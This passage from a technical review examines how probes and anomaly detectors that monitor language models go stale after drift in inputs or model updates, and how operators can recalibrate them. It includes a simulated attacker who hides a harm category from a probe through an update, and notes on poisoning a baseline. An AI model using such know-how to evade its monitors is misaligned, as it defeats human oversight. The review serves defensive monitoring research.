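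The science questions were the main exception. The detectors did badly on them even though the two behaviours were well separated. By accident, "true" was the right answer to more than 99 per cent of the easy questions, and "false" to more than 99 per cent of the hard ones. The poor result is the study's clearest sign that a change in normal inputs spoiled the ranking. But the population questions had an equally extreme reversal, and Mistral's detectors did well on them.

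### Unfamiliar names and unfamiliar light

In EleutherAI's original version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. The average AUROC was 0.95. When the researchers introduced more names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did the same or worse on every task except modular addition. Johnston and colleagues plot the losses without giving numbers, and describe many of them as large. EleutherAI's first report gives 0.87 as the best average for a baseline fitted only to trusted data with varied names. That detector used a different method from the one that scored 0.95, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of the names.

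Part of the loss came from making the test fairer. With a single normal name, a detector could succeed by flagging every prompt without "Alice" in it. But the extra names also meant that normal test prompts contained names that were not in the baseline data. Like unfamiliar light on a camera, unfamiliar names raise the anomaly score although nothing unusual has happened.

This can spoil the ranking as well as the threshold. Suppose the unreliable rule moves a model's activations by 2 units in one direction, while unfamiliar names move them by 0, 2 or 4 units in another, where one unit is the spread of the reference data. The squared distances are 0, 4 and 16 for normal prompts, and 4, 8 and 20 for anomalous ones. The AUROC would be 1 without the variation in names, but it is 0.72 because a normal prompt with a very unfamiliar name scores above some anomalous prompts.

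If the reference set had included a wide range of names, so that the measured spread in their direction was four times as large, the names would add only 0, 0.25 or 1 to the squared distance, and the AUROC would return to 1. The same arithmetic applies to seasons, provided the harmless variation and the anomaly lie in different directions. If they lie in the same direction, a wider reference set would hide the anomaly too.

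EleutherAI's results also suggest that newer data can help even without labels. A method given the unlabelled test questions as well as the trusted ones reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It looked for ways in which the new data varied more than the old. The anomalous prompts supplied some of that variation, so the method would be less useful if anomalies were rare. EleutherAI described its overall results as discouraging and gave the approach a lower priority.

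### No dated test of a one-class baseline

No study published in 2026 appears to have followed a one-class detector of language-model activations or agent behaviour over calendar time, though research on the detectors themselves continues. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small random changes to a model's weights and check whether its performance on a new input rises and falls with its performance on trusted examples. The method achieved AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

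Such tests do not show how the detector would handle harmless drift. Keenan and colleagues also count it as a success when their method flags unfamiliar kinds of image. But if users of a monitored model took up a harmless new activity, flagging it as unfamiliar would be a false alarm.

Some developers design their detectors to be updated. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that compares prompts with stored examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Its thresholds come from 100 synthetic prompts, and its designers expect real users' behaviour to drift away from any fixed set of examples. Users can therefore mark alerts as right or wrong, and the system tests any revised set of examples against the old one before adopting it.

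Other systems monitor changes in attacks. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) signals when the mix of incoming attacks has changed enough to justify recalibration. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a labelled safety classifier in production through six rounds of updates. Each round begins when the system confirms that the classifier has failed on a new form of jailbreak or a new category of harm, rather than on a fixed schedule. Neither trigger responds to a rise in false alarms on harmless traffic.

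## Detectors when the model itself is updated

A model update can change the activations that a detector reads, and the effect on a linear probe depends on the direction of the change. The probe gives an input with activations x the score

s(x) = w · x + b

where w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. If an update moves the activations of harmless prompts by d on average, their average score changes by

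w · d = ‖w‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and w. A large movement at right angles to w leaves the average score where it was, while a small one along w can carry many harmless prompts over the threshold. An update can also change the spread of the scores, or turn the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts away from w, so that the probe ranks them less well.

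Ordinary training does not prevent a layer's activations from shifting. It adjusts the model's layers together to improve the output, so later layers can adapt when an earlier layer's activations shift. The probe is not part of the model, so training leaves it unchanged.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. Engineers use it to save memory and try to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, usually to change its behaviour.

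Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that needs few computing resources. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction BA has rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on a compressed model, typically one stored at 4 bits per weight.

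In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how well labelled probes work after these changes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes had four purposes: to detect harmful requests, to detect personal data, to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming (the refusal probe), and to tell high-stakes from low-stakes situations in artificial examples. Duan trained each probe five times at each of six depths in the network, then applied it unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Three of these, all compression methods, were available only for Qwen, so the test covered 2,520 combinations (cells) of model, update, probe, depth and training run.

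| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging means adding BA to W once instead of computing it separately each time. This should make no difference beyond rounding, and it made almost none here.

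The 720 LoRA cells come from six fine-tuned models, and the merged cells use the same six, so the number of cells makes the evidence look larger than it is. The difference from compression is too large for this to matter much, but the percentages could be quite different for other fine-tuning data.

The gap between LoRA and QLoRA is less certain. Duan's QLoRA figure comes only from training on safety data, whereas the LoRA figure averages over training on safety data, privacy data and general instructions. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) later used both methods to train on the same examples of refusals. QLoRA damaged ordinary probes more than LoRA did in two of their four comparisons and less in the other two.

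The purpose of the probe mattered as much as the kind of update:

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −8.7 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −6.9 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −1.7 points |

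These shares include the compressed models, where large drops were rare and made up only 16 of the 768. After fine-tuning alone, therefore, at least 82 per cent of the personal-data cells had a large drop, compared with at most 12 per cent of the refusal cells.

Part of the reason may be that some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data from text, which could disturb the activations that the probe used. But other fine-tuning targeted refusals, and the refusal probes held up well. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow feature, which may lie along directions with little variation that fine-tuning easily displaces, though the study did not test this.

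In most cases the information was still in the activations but had moved. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations in 42 cells recovered a median of 98.1 per cent of the lost AUROC, which would have been impossible if fine-tuning had erased the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Shire and Kim found much the same on other models. Both studies also tried repairs that need no new labels.

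### A frozen threshold after public releases

Shire and Kim measured how detectors perform at an old threshold after a model is updated, whereas Duan measured ranking. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and kept both probes and thresholds fixed through 16 publicly released model updates. They repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, which gave 18 cells, each pairing one update with one dataset. They counted a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

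Their first phase covered seven updates. Six went from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to the chat model that its developer made from it. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells. The second phase covered nine updates, nearly all from one chat model to a later version or training stage. There the rate at least doubled in two cells and fell by more than half in one. These are some of the results:

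| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
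| Tülu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst cell, the first in the table, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The ratio is 17.4 rather than about 15 because Shire and Kim averaged it over many random splits of the harmless prompts. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more.

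Wherever false alarms at least doubled, the detection rate rose too, because harmful and harmless prompts had both moved towards the threshold. The extra false alarms affect ordinary users. After the first Mistral update, a probe in the middle of the network flagged 48.0 per cent of a set of safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, up from 5.3 per cent before the update.

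Chat models may change less than base models when they are updated. After each of the four later training steps that Shire and Kim tested on OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the false-positive rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. *The Base Case*, an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim cite, found that updates to an already trained chat model moved a threshold less than updates to a base model did.

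But the two phases differ in other ways. In the first, the researchers gave chat models text without the formatting these models expect, and they used different datasets and fewer harmless prompts. The results also depend on which token the activations come from. When the researchers took activations only from the end of the prompt, neither of the second phase's two large increases remained, and two updates cut the false-positive rate by at least half. Four of the ten increases in the main results were also so close to twofold that a different split of the harmless prompts could put them below it.

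Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data, so that only the training data differed. After safety training, the false-positive rate was 5 to 7 times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as after general instruction training. This error was largest after 25 steps and did not grow with longer training. Each dataset had only one training run. One of the two safety datasets overlapped with the test prompts, but the other gave a similar result.

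The formula at the start of this section helps to explain the difference. The safety training moved the activations somewhat further than the general instructions did, and far more of that movement affected the score. Distances here are measured in units of one standard deviation of a single activation. After 400 steps, the general instructions had moved the activations for harmless prompts by 16.1 units in one layer, but only about 0.05 units of this was along the probe's direction. The safety data without the overlap had moved them by 25.1 units, including about 1.2 units along the probe's direction towards the harmful side.

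### Why the two studies disagree about which probes are stale

Duan flags a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. By that standard, none of the 18 cells in Shire and Kim is stale, although the false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of them. AUROC stays the same when the scores change but keep their order. In most of the cells where the false-positive rate moved, changes in the mean and spread of the scores for harmless inputs together accounted for the move. The change in the mean alone accounted for it in only a minority of those cells.

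The criteria can also conflict in the opposite direction. A probe whose AUROC drops from 0.99 to 0.93 is stale by Duan's standard even if it still flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts. Duan reports no false-positive rates at the old thresholds, so we don't know how many of the 1,752 cells without a large drop needed a new threshold.

Compression looks safe in Duan's results, but another anonymous submission, cited by Shire and Kim, leaves some doubt. In that submission, a probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after engineers compressed the model by pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero.

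AUROC fell by a median of 0.009 in Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiments and 0.037 in Duan's, so different criteria don't fully explain the gap between their results. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each probe, tuned its settings, averaged activations over the prompt and trained on 3,200 examples. Duan used fixed layers, the last token's activations and fewer than 600 examples. Shire and Kim found AUROC losses of up to 0.157 when they used an untuned probe on other layers. A carefully built probe therefore probably loses less AUROC after fine-tuning, but neither study varied these choices one at a time.

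### Checks that notice the damage

After an update, an operator can run stored prompts through the new model and compare the scores with the old ones. Shire and Kim tried several such checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from their first phase. On average, about 103 of these were damaged and 53 were not.

| Check | Damaged cells caught | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUROC, or AUROC below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
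| Estimate of the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting false alarms is the most direct method, but it is imprecise. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1 per cent threshold, the operator expects about ten alarms but could easily get seven or thirteen by chance. The estimate from the mean and spread uses all 1,000 scores, so it is steadier, but it depends on the scores following a bell curve.

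The problem with AUROC also applies to the checks. A fifth check, average thresholded confidence, ranked damaged cells above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimate did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), but it caught only 47.9 per cent of the damaged cells at the cut-off used.

Comparing the old and new activations directly is a poor substitute for testing the detector on the updated model. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity, equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

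Duan tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model, using facts such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For a family of updates missing from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for simple averages of past results. The predictions could help an operator with hundreds of probes decide which to check first. However, they only cover changes in how well a probe ranks inputs, so they would miss most of the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found.

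Testing on harmless prompts also cannot reveal that a probe has stopped detecting one kind of attack. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs, while the AUROC check and the estimated false-positive rate both looked normal. A further check on 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per category detected every such case. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

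### Probes that carry over between models

Some probes still rank inputs much as before after a change much larger than a routine update. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning models were made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

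In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The change in AUROC on the main test set ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. Turning alone would have left the probes on the distilled models with 82 to 86 per cent of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but they kept 88 to 98 per cent. Much of the turn was into directions along which the prompts hardly varied, so it did little to mix the two groups.

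Tsatsos judged the probes by AUROC, so the result does not mean that an operator could have kept the old thresholds. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless but alarming prompts in a second test set. Shire and Kim point out that this share was higher on the distilled models than before the transfer.

A probe cannot normally move between unrelated models, whose activations may differ in number and have no common coordinates. Bakker and Louizos get round this by describing an input by its position relative to a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. For an input with activations g(x) and an anchor a with activations g(a), the coordinate is the angle between them:

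r(x, a) = arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The main version joins the activations of all layers into one list before measuring the angles, so nobody has to match the layers of one model to those of another.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes on these angles in one model and applied them to others. Averaged within each kind of task, the transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between a Llama and a Mistral model with the same number of activations. Even with angles, transfer could fail badly. A transferred probe for whether a mathematical answer would be correct scored 0.52 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, while a newly trained probe scored 0.79.

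The anchored probes also degraded less after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning two Qwen models on refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 8.0 to 9.8 points on the smaller model and 4.8 to 8.1 on the larger. Anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the smaller model and 0.1 to 1.2 on the larger. The anchors may not account for all of the difference, because the anchored probes combined six layers, while the figures for ordinary probes average six single-layer probes. On the larger model, anchored probes that used one layer at a time did no better than ordinary ones.

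*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that "mean-shift" probes, which have no settings to tune, transferred as well as or better than tuned logistic regression. Aligning two models' activations more closely did not make probes transfer better. This fits the finding that centred kernel alignment can be high even when a threshold has failed, because it averages similarity over thousands of directions and a probe depends on only one.

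### Changes that nobody announces

A customer who monitors another company's model can recheck a detector after an update only if they know the update happened. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. The weights may stay the same, for example when a provider changes a safety filter or the rule that decides which model answers a request.

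Even an announced model change is easy to miss. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) discusses an October 2026 changelog entry in which Google stated that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Software that used the old name would have kept working, but with the new model. The paper also found that OpenAI and Mistral had given less notice of changes than the minimum they promise.

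Customers can test from outside whether a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters have changed. The test by Chauvin and colleagues uses a single output token and compares the average log probabilities of the possible tokens. It can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

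A test this sensitive needs a measured noise floor, the amount of change seen even when the model has not been updated. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measures it by running one model twice with the inputs batched differently, which slightly alters the rounding, and counting how often the model's decisions differ. The researchers can then attribute only differences above this level to an update.

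Rounding has very little effect on probes that score the prompt. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changes of batch size and numerical precision flipped fewer than one verdict in a thousand. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor, the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3 per cent of its value, so rounding cannot explain a doubling. Rounding has a larger effect on probes that score the model's answers, because it can change one word and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

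Behaviour is noisier than activations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, put the same questions to each model twice, for example on whether it would accept more resources than a task needs. In a typical case the share of acceptable answers differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds. The smallest change that such a test will detect four times out of five is

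2.8 × the standard error of the difference

which came to about 3 points for a Qwen model that reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for a Llama model. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

Kaplan then fine-tuned the Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned first, its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. A customer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the difference.

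Kaplan also tracked how far the activations moved along a direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct advice moved them without making the model's answers worse, and training on harmful advice then moved them further, by about half as much. Movement in the activations is therefore good evidence that somebody has changed a model, but weak evidence that the change is harmful.

### What an update might do to a one-class baseline

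None of these studies tested a one-class baseline. The results showing damage come from probes trained on labelled data, on open models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading companies' models. There is still reason to expect one-class baselines to be more fragile, because a probe responds only to movement along w, while the distance from the normal centre grows with movement in almost any direction.

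Shire and Kim's fine-tuning on general instructions gives a sense of the scale. It moved harmless prompts by 16.1 units, almost none of it along the probe's direction. Suppose a baseline measured the distance from the old centre over the same 4,096 activations, each divided by its standard deviation. If the activations varied independently, harmless prompts would originally lie about √4,096 = 64 units from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. After the update, the typical distance would be

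√(4,096 + 16.1²) ≈ 66.0

This is nearly three standard deviations higher, enough to raise a false-positive rate of 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. Real activations are correlated, which makes normal distances vary more and would reduce this increase, perhaps greatly. The calculation shows only that an update can barely affect a probe and still disrupt a distance-based baseline.

Existing one-class detectors have this weakness in their design. The score in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, for example, uses every dimension. Chen and colleagues rescale some of their distances to run from 0 to 1, and one version sets the ends of the scale at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training distances. If an update pushed most harmless prompts past the upper end, those prompts would get the same maximum score as harmful ones, and no threshold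 could separate them until somebody refitted the scale.

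## What re-fitting changes, and which data to use

An operator with a stale detector can replace only its threshold or the whole detector. The table lists four levels of refitting, from least to most effort.

| Refit | What the operator needs | What it can cure |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Typical harmless cases, scored with the current model | A wrong false-positive rate |
| Re-centre the scores or inputs | Current cases with the same mix of harmless and harmful as before | A wrong false-positive rate and, for a distance-based baseline, a ranking spoiled by a uniform shift |
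| Realign new activations with old ones | The same unlabelled prompts, run through the old and new models | A ranking spoiled by a model update |
| Retrain the detector | Labelled cases for a probe, normal cases for a one-class baseline | A ranking spoiled by new inputs or a model update, and a new definition of normal |

None of these methods helps once the data no longer contain the information that separates normal from bad cases. Realignment and retraining also change the scores, so the operator has to recheck the threshold afterwards.

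### Re-setting the threshold

Shire and Kim tried the repair that took the least work on the nine cells of their first phase. An update had at least doubled the false alarms in eight of them. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that 1 per cent of them reached it. This brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With 1,000 fresh prompts from the same source, the rate was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

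The new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. After the worst Mistral update, detection was 79.1 per cent at the old threshold and 35.1 per cent at the new one, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update. For the other models, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

The ratios above are averages over many random choices of prompts, whereas an operator makes only one choice. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless cases a threshold needs:

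n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable error as a share of that target. Keeping the rate within a quarter of a 1 per cent target takes 6,400 harmless cases, and a 0.1 per cent target takes 64,000. With 1,000 cases and a 1 per cent target, the same rule gives a margin of 63 per cent of the target, so the real rate could be from about 0.4 to 1.6 per cent.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, refits several thresholds at once. At each release, the method builds a new map from raw scores to false-positive rates, so that a converted score of 0.5 always means a rate of 0.1 per cent and a score of 0.3 means 1 per cent. Teams that log cases at one level and block them at another can then keep their settings. Berlin fitted the map to 59,706 legitimate card payments and tested it on 139,315 others. At a target of 1 per cent the actual rate was 1.023 per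 cent, and at a target of 0.01 per cent it was 0.0093 per cent, or 13 payments. Both groups came from the same dataset, so the test shows how precise the map is but not how long it stays accurate.

The harmless cases must also resemble the traffic the detector will run on. Shire and Kim cite *The Base Case*, which found that re-setting a threshold on harmless prompts from a different population left the rate off target. An operator without a suitable set can instead keep the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled live prompts. In Shire and Kim's test, this gave a rate of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. The method works only while the share of harmful prompts stays the same.

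### Re-centring the scores or inputs

Re-centring the scores means rescaling them so that harmless cases have their old mean and spread again. This keeps the cases in the same order, so it is equivalent to moving the threshold from T to

T′ = μ₁ + (T − μ₀) σ₁ / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the change, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. If the mean rises from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a threshold of 2.33 becomes 3.80. The calculation draws on every harmless score instead of only the highest few, which makes it steadier when cases are scarce. It gives the wrong threshold if the shape of the distribution has changed as well.

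Operators can also re-centre the inputs. Shire and Kim's probes subtract each activation's average over the training prompts and divide by its standard deviation before computing the weighted sum. Updating only the averages does not change a linear probe's ranking, but a new centre can restore the ranking of a one-class baseline, as in the earlier example with shifted values. Updating the standard deviations too can change a probe's ranking, because it changes how much each activation counts.

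The new averages have to come from the same mix of cases as the old ones. Half of the prompts that trained these probes were harmful. When Shire and Kim re-estimated the averages and standard deviations on a set that was also half harmful, the false-positive rate was between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. When they used traffic with 1 per cent harmful prompts, the rate was 5 to 10 times its target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other. Re-estimating on this traffic was worse than keeping the old values in eight of the nine cells.

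The wrong mix can do this even when neither the users nor the model have changed. Suppose harmful cases score 3 standard deviations above harmless ones on average. The centre of a balanced set is then 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and a threshold that 1 per cent of harmless cases reach is 0.83 above that centre. If the operator re-centres on harmless traffic alone and keeps the threshold at 0.83, the harmless mean becomes the new centre, and about 20 per cent of harmless cases reach the threshold.

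### Realigning activations

Realignment is for updates that have changed the activations so that the probe's old weights no longer point in the right direction. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and updated models, then fits a map A that converts each new list of activations x′ to approximately the old list x. The old probe then scores Ax′ instead of x′. The prompts don't need labels because the fit uses only the pairs of activations.

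Duan tested this on 216 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run. Of these, 111 needed repair, including 51 of the 54 combinations for personal data, the most fragile kind of probe. Realignment repaired all 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe whose AUROC has fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 meets the second condition before any repair.

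The recoveries were much better than the standard required. The personal-data probes originally had an AUROC of 0.855. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan fitted maps to mismatched pairs of activations, the probes became much worse, so the benefit came from matching the two models' activations on the same prompts.

Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, ridge regression and Procrustes, on 27 updates and fine-tuned models. Ridge regression can stretch and shrink the activations as well as rotate them, while Procrustes can only rotate or reflect them. With either map, no probe was stale by Duan's AUROC criteria. But the false-positive rate at the old threshold was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

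The two studies used realignment to repair different faults, so their results don't conflict. Duan's probes had lost AUROC, and realignment restored it. Shire and Kim's probes had kept their AUROC, so their ranking needed no repair. Their harmless scores had moved relative to the threshold, and the maps did not move them back exactly.

Even with a good approximate map, the old threshold can be wrong. If the realigned harmless scores have the right mean but a spread 20 per cent too small, only about 0.2 per cent of them reach a threshold meant for 1 per cent, even if they are in exactly the right order. Shire and Kim's comparisons of the two maps gave mixed evidence on whether such shrinking explains their result. Whether or not it does, Duan's 111 successes do not show that the old thresholds would have worked, and an operator who realigns a probe should reset its threshold afterwards.

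### Retraining the detector

After a model update, an operator can often retrain a probe without labelling anything new. Labels that describe the prompt, such as whether it requests malware, are still correct, so the operator can run the original prompts through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting activations. Realignment is then mainly useful when the training prompts are no longer available. Labels that describe the old model's answers may be wrong for the new model, because it may answer differently.

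Retraining a probe gains little if the old one still ranks inputs as well as it did before. When Shire and Kim refitted probes on updated models, the AUROC was typically only 0.002 higher than that of the unchanged probes. The new probe still needs a threshold, so retraining doesn't spare the operator the simpler repair of setting a new one.

If users or attackers have changed, somebody has to judge the new cases, because the old labels don't cover them. Letting the detector label its own training data avoids this work but can pass its mistakes on to the next version, as Piet and colleagues found with jailbreaks. A one-class baseline needs no examples of harm, so retraining it takes less work, but people still have to decide whether the new cases are acceptable before adding them.

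Another option for a new model is to use the anchored probes of Bakker and Louizos, which need only a single unlabelled run of the anchor prompts on that model, with no map to fit. The probes lose some accuracy when moved between unrelated models. On one dataset of safe and unsafe answers, their average AUROC was 94.9 per cent on the models they were trained on and 86.4 per cent on other models, even after the researchers chose the source probe that had transferred best elsewhere.

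### A fixed period or a moving window

Each of these repairs requires choosing which period the data should come from. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared two choices of period for monitoring a group of AI agents. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, is the simplest form of one-class baseline. It takes the mean and standard deviation of a reference period and raises an alarm when a new value lies too many standard deviations from the mean.

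The researchers simulated five agents, each a small language model with its own memory. The agents questioned one another on 50 topics, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Agents were right to learn the new answers, because those that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20 per cent accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. At each step, the researchers compared the agents' answers and reduced them to one number describing the group's state.

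When the limits were fixed using steps 100 to 300, this number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. When the limits were recalculated from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them. The fixed chart failed much as the Aalborg results suggest it would, because normal behaviour moved away from the conditions in the reference period.

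We can't tell from the simulation how quickly this would happen in practice, because the researchers chose how often the answers changed. They plot the comparison for one run and give no alarm counts. They also computed the group's state from all the steps together, including later ones, which a live monitor could not do.

A moving window stops raising alarms about a lasting change because the change becomes part of the reference. Suppose the monitored number rises by δ and stays there. Once j of the w values in the window date from after the rise, the window's mean has risen by δj/w. The gap between new values and the mean has therefore shrunk to

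δ(1 − j/w)

and it reaches zero when the new values fill the window. Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm rate then returns to its ordinary level, provided that the values are independent and the change shifts them all equally.

The alarms may stop much sooner than that, because a mix of old and new values in the window raises its standard deviation and so widens the limits. With a window of 200 steps, limits at three standard deviations and a rise of four standard deviations, a typical new value is back inside the limits after nine steps. An operator who uses a moving window should therefore investigate the first alarms even if they soon stop.

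### A vetted reference set and an old baseline

Updating a baseline, or tampering with it, can make harmful changes count as normal along with harmless ones. An operator who updates a baseline therefore also needs a fixed standard to compare it with.

That standard includes a reference set of cases that people have checked. Shire and Kim stress that the stored prompts must be inaccessible to attackers, which means limiting who can write to the set as well as who can read it. The operator has to keep the prompts themselves, because old scores can't be used after an update. The set has to grow as new kinds of harmless use appear, but a person should review each addition and the operator should keep the earlier versions.

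The other part is to keep the old baseline running without letting it raise alarms. Suppose the old baseline flags 300 of last week's 10,000 sessions and a newly fitted one flags 100. The refit has reclassified as normal the sessions that only the old baseline flags, and people can label a random sample of them. If all 100 sessions in a sample are harmless, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the whole group are harmful. Running known bad cases through both baselines shows whether the new one misses any that the old one detects.

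If the baseline is built from the model's activations and the model has changed, the operator should first rebuild the old baseline by running its original reference cases through the new model. Otherwise, comparing the old and new baselines mixes the effect of the model update with the effect of the new data.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can adapt to every legitimate change and still catch every adversary. They prove only part of this, for charts with moving windows. Their charts also work from a single number, whereas a reviewer can read the sessions and judge what the agents did. Keeping both baselines shows the reviewer which sessions to read, though it doesn't remove the trade-off.

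### Baselines for recurring conditions

Neither a fixed period nor a short moving window suits conditions that come and go. On Saturday, a five-day window contains only weekdays, and on Monday it still includes weekend data. An operator could instead keep a baseline for each condition and reuse it when the condition returns. The evidence on how well this works comes from factory images, a stadium camera and a gas compressor.

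Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, kept a separate set of normal reference images for each product in a factory. Their system compares small patches of each new image with every reference set and uses the set that fits best. In a test with 30 industrial and medical categories, it chose the right set for all 10,900 images.

Choosing the wrong reference set can make anomaly detection less accurate. When an older selection rule compared pictures of cables with reference images of metal nuts, normal parts of the cable looked anomalous. Another rule assigned only 4 of 2,162 images to the wrong set, yet the average score for locating defects fell by 1.55 percentage points.

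Separate baselines also avoid the loss of accuracy on earlier data that repeated updating can cause. One detector, updated for each new group of products, began 6.1 AUROC points ahead of a version with frozen baselines. On the products it had learned earlier, it lost 6.4 points during later updates and finished slightly behind. By the same logic, an operator who overwrites a winter baseline with summer data may have to rebuild it the next winter.

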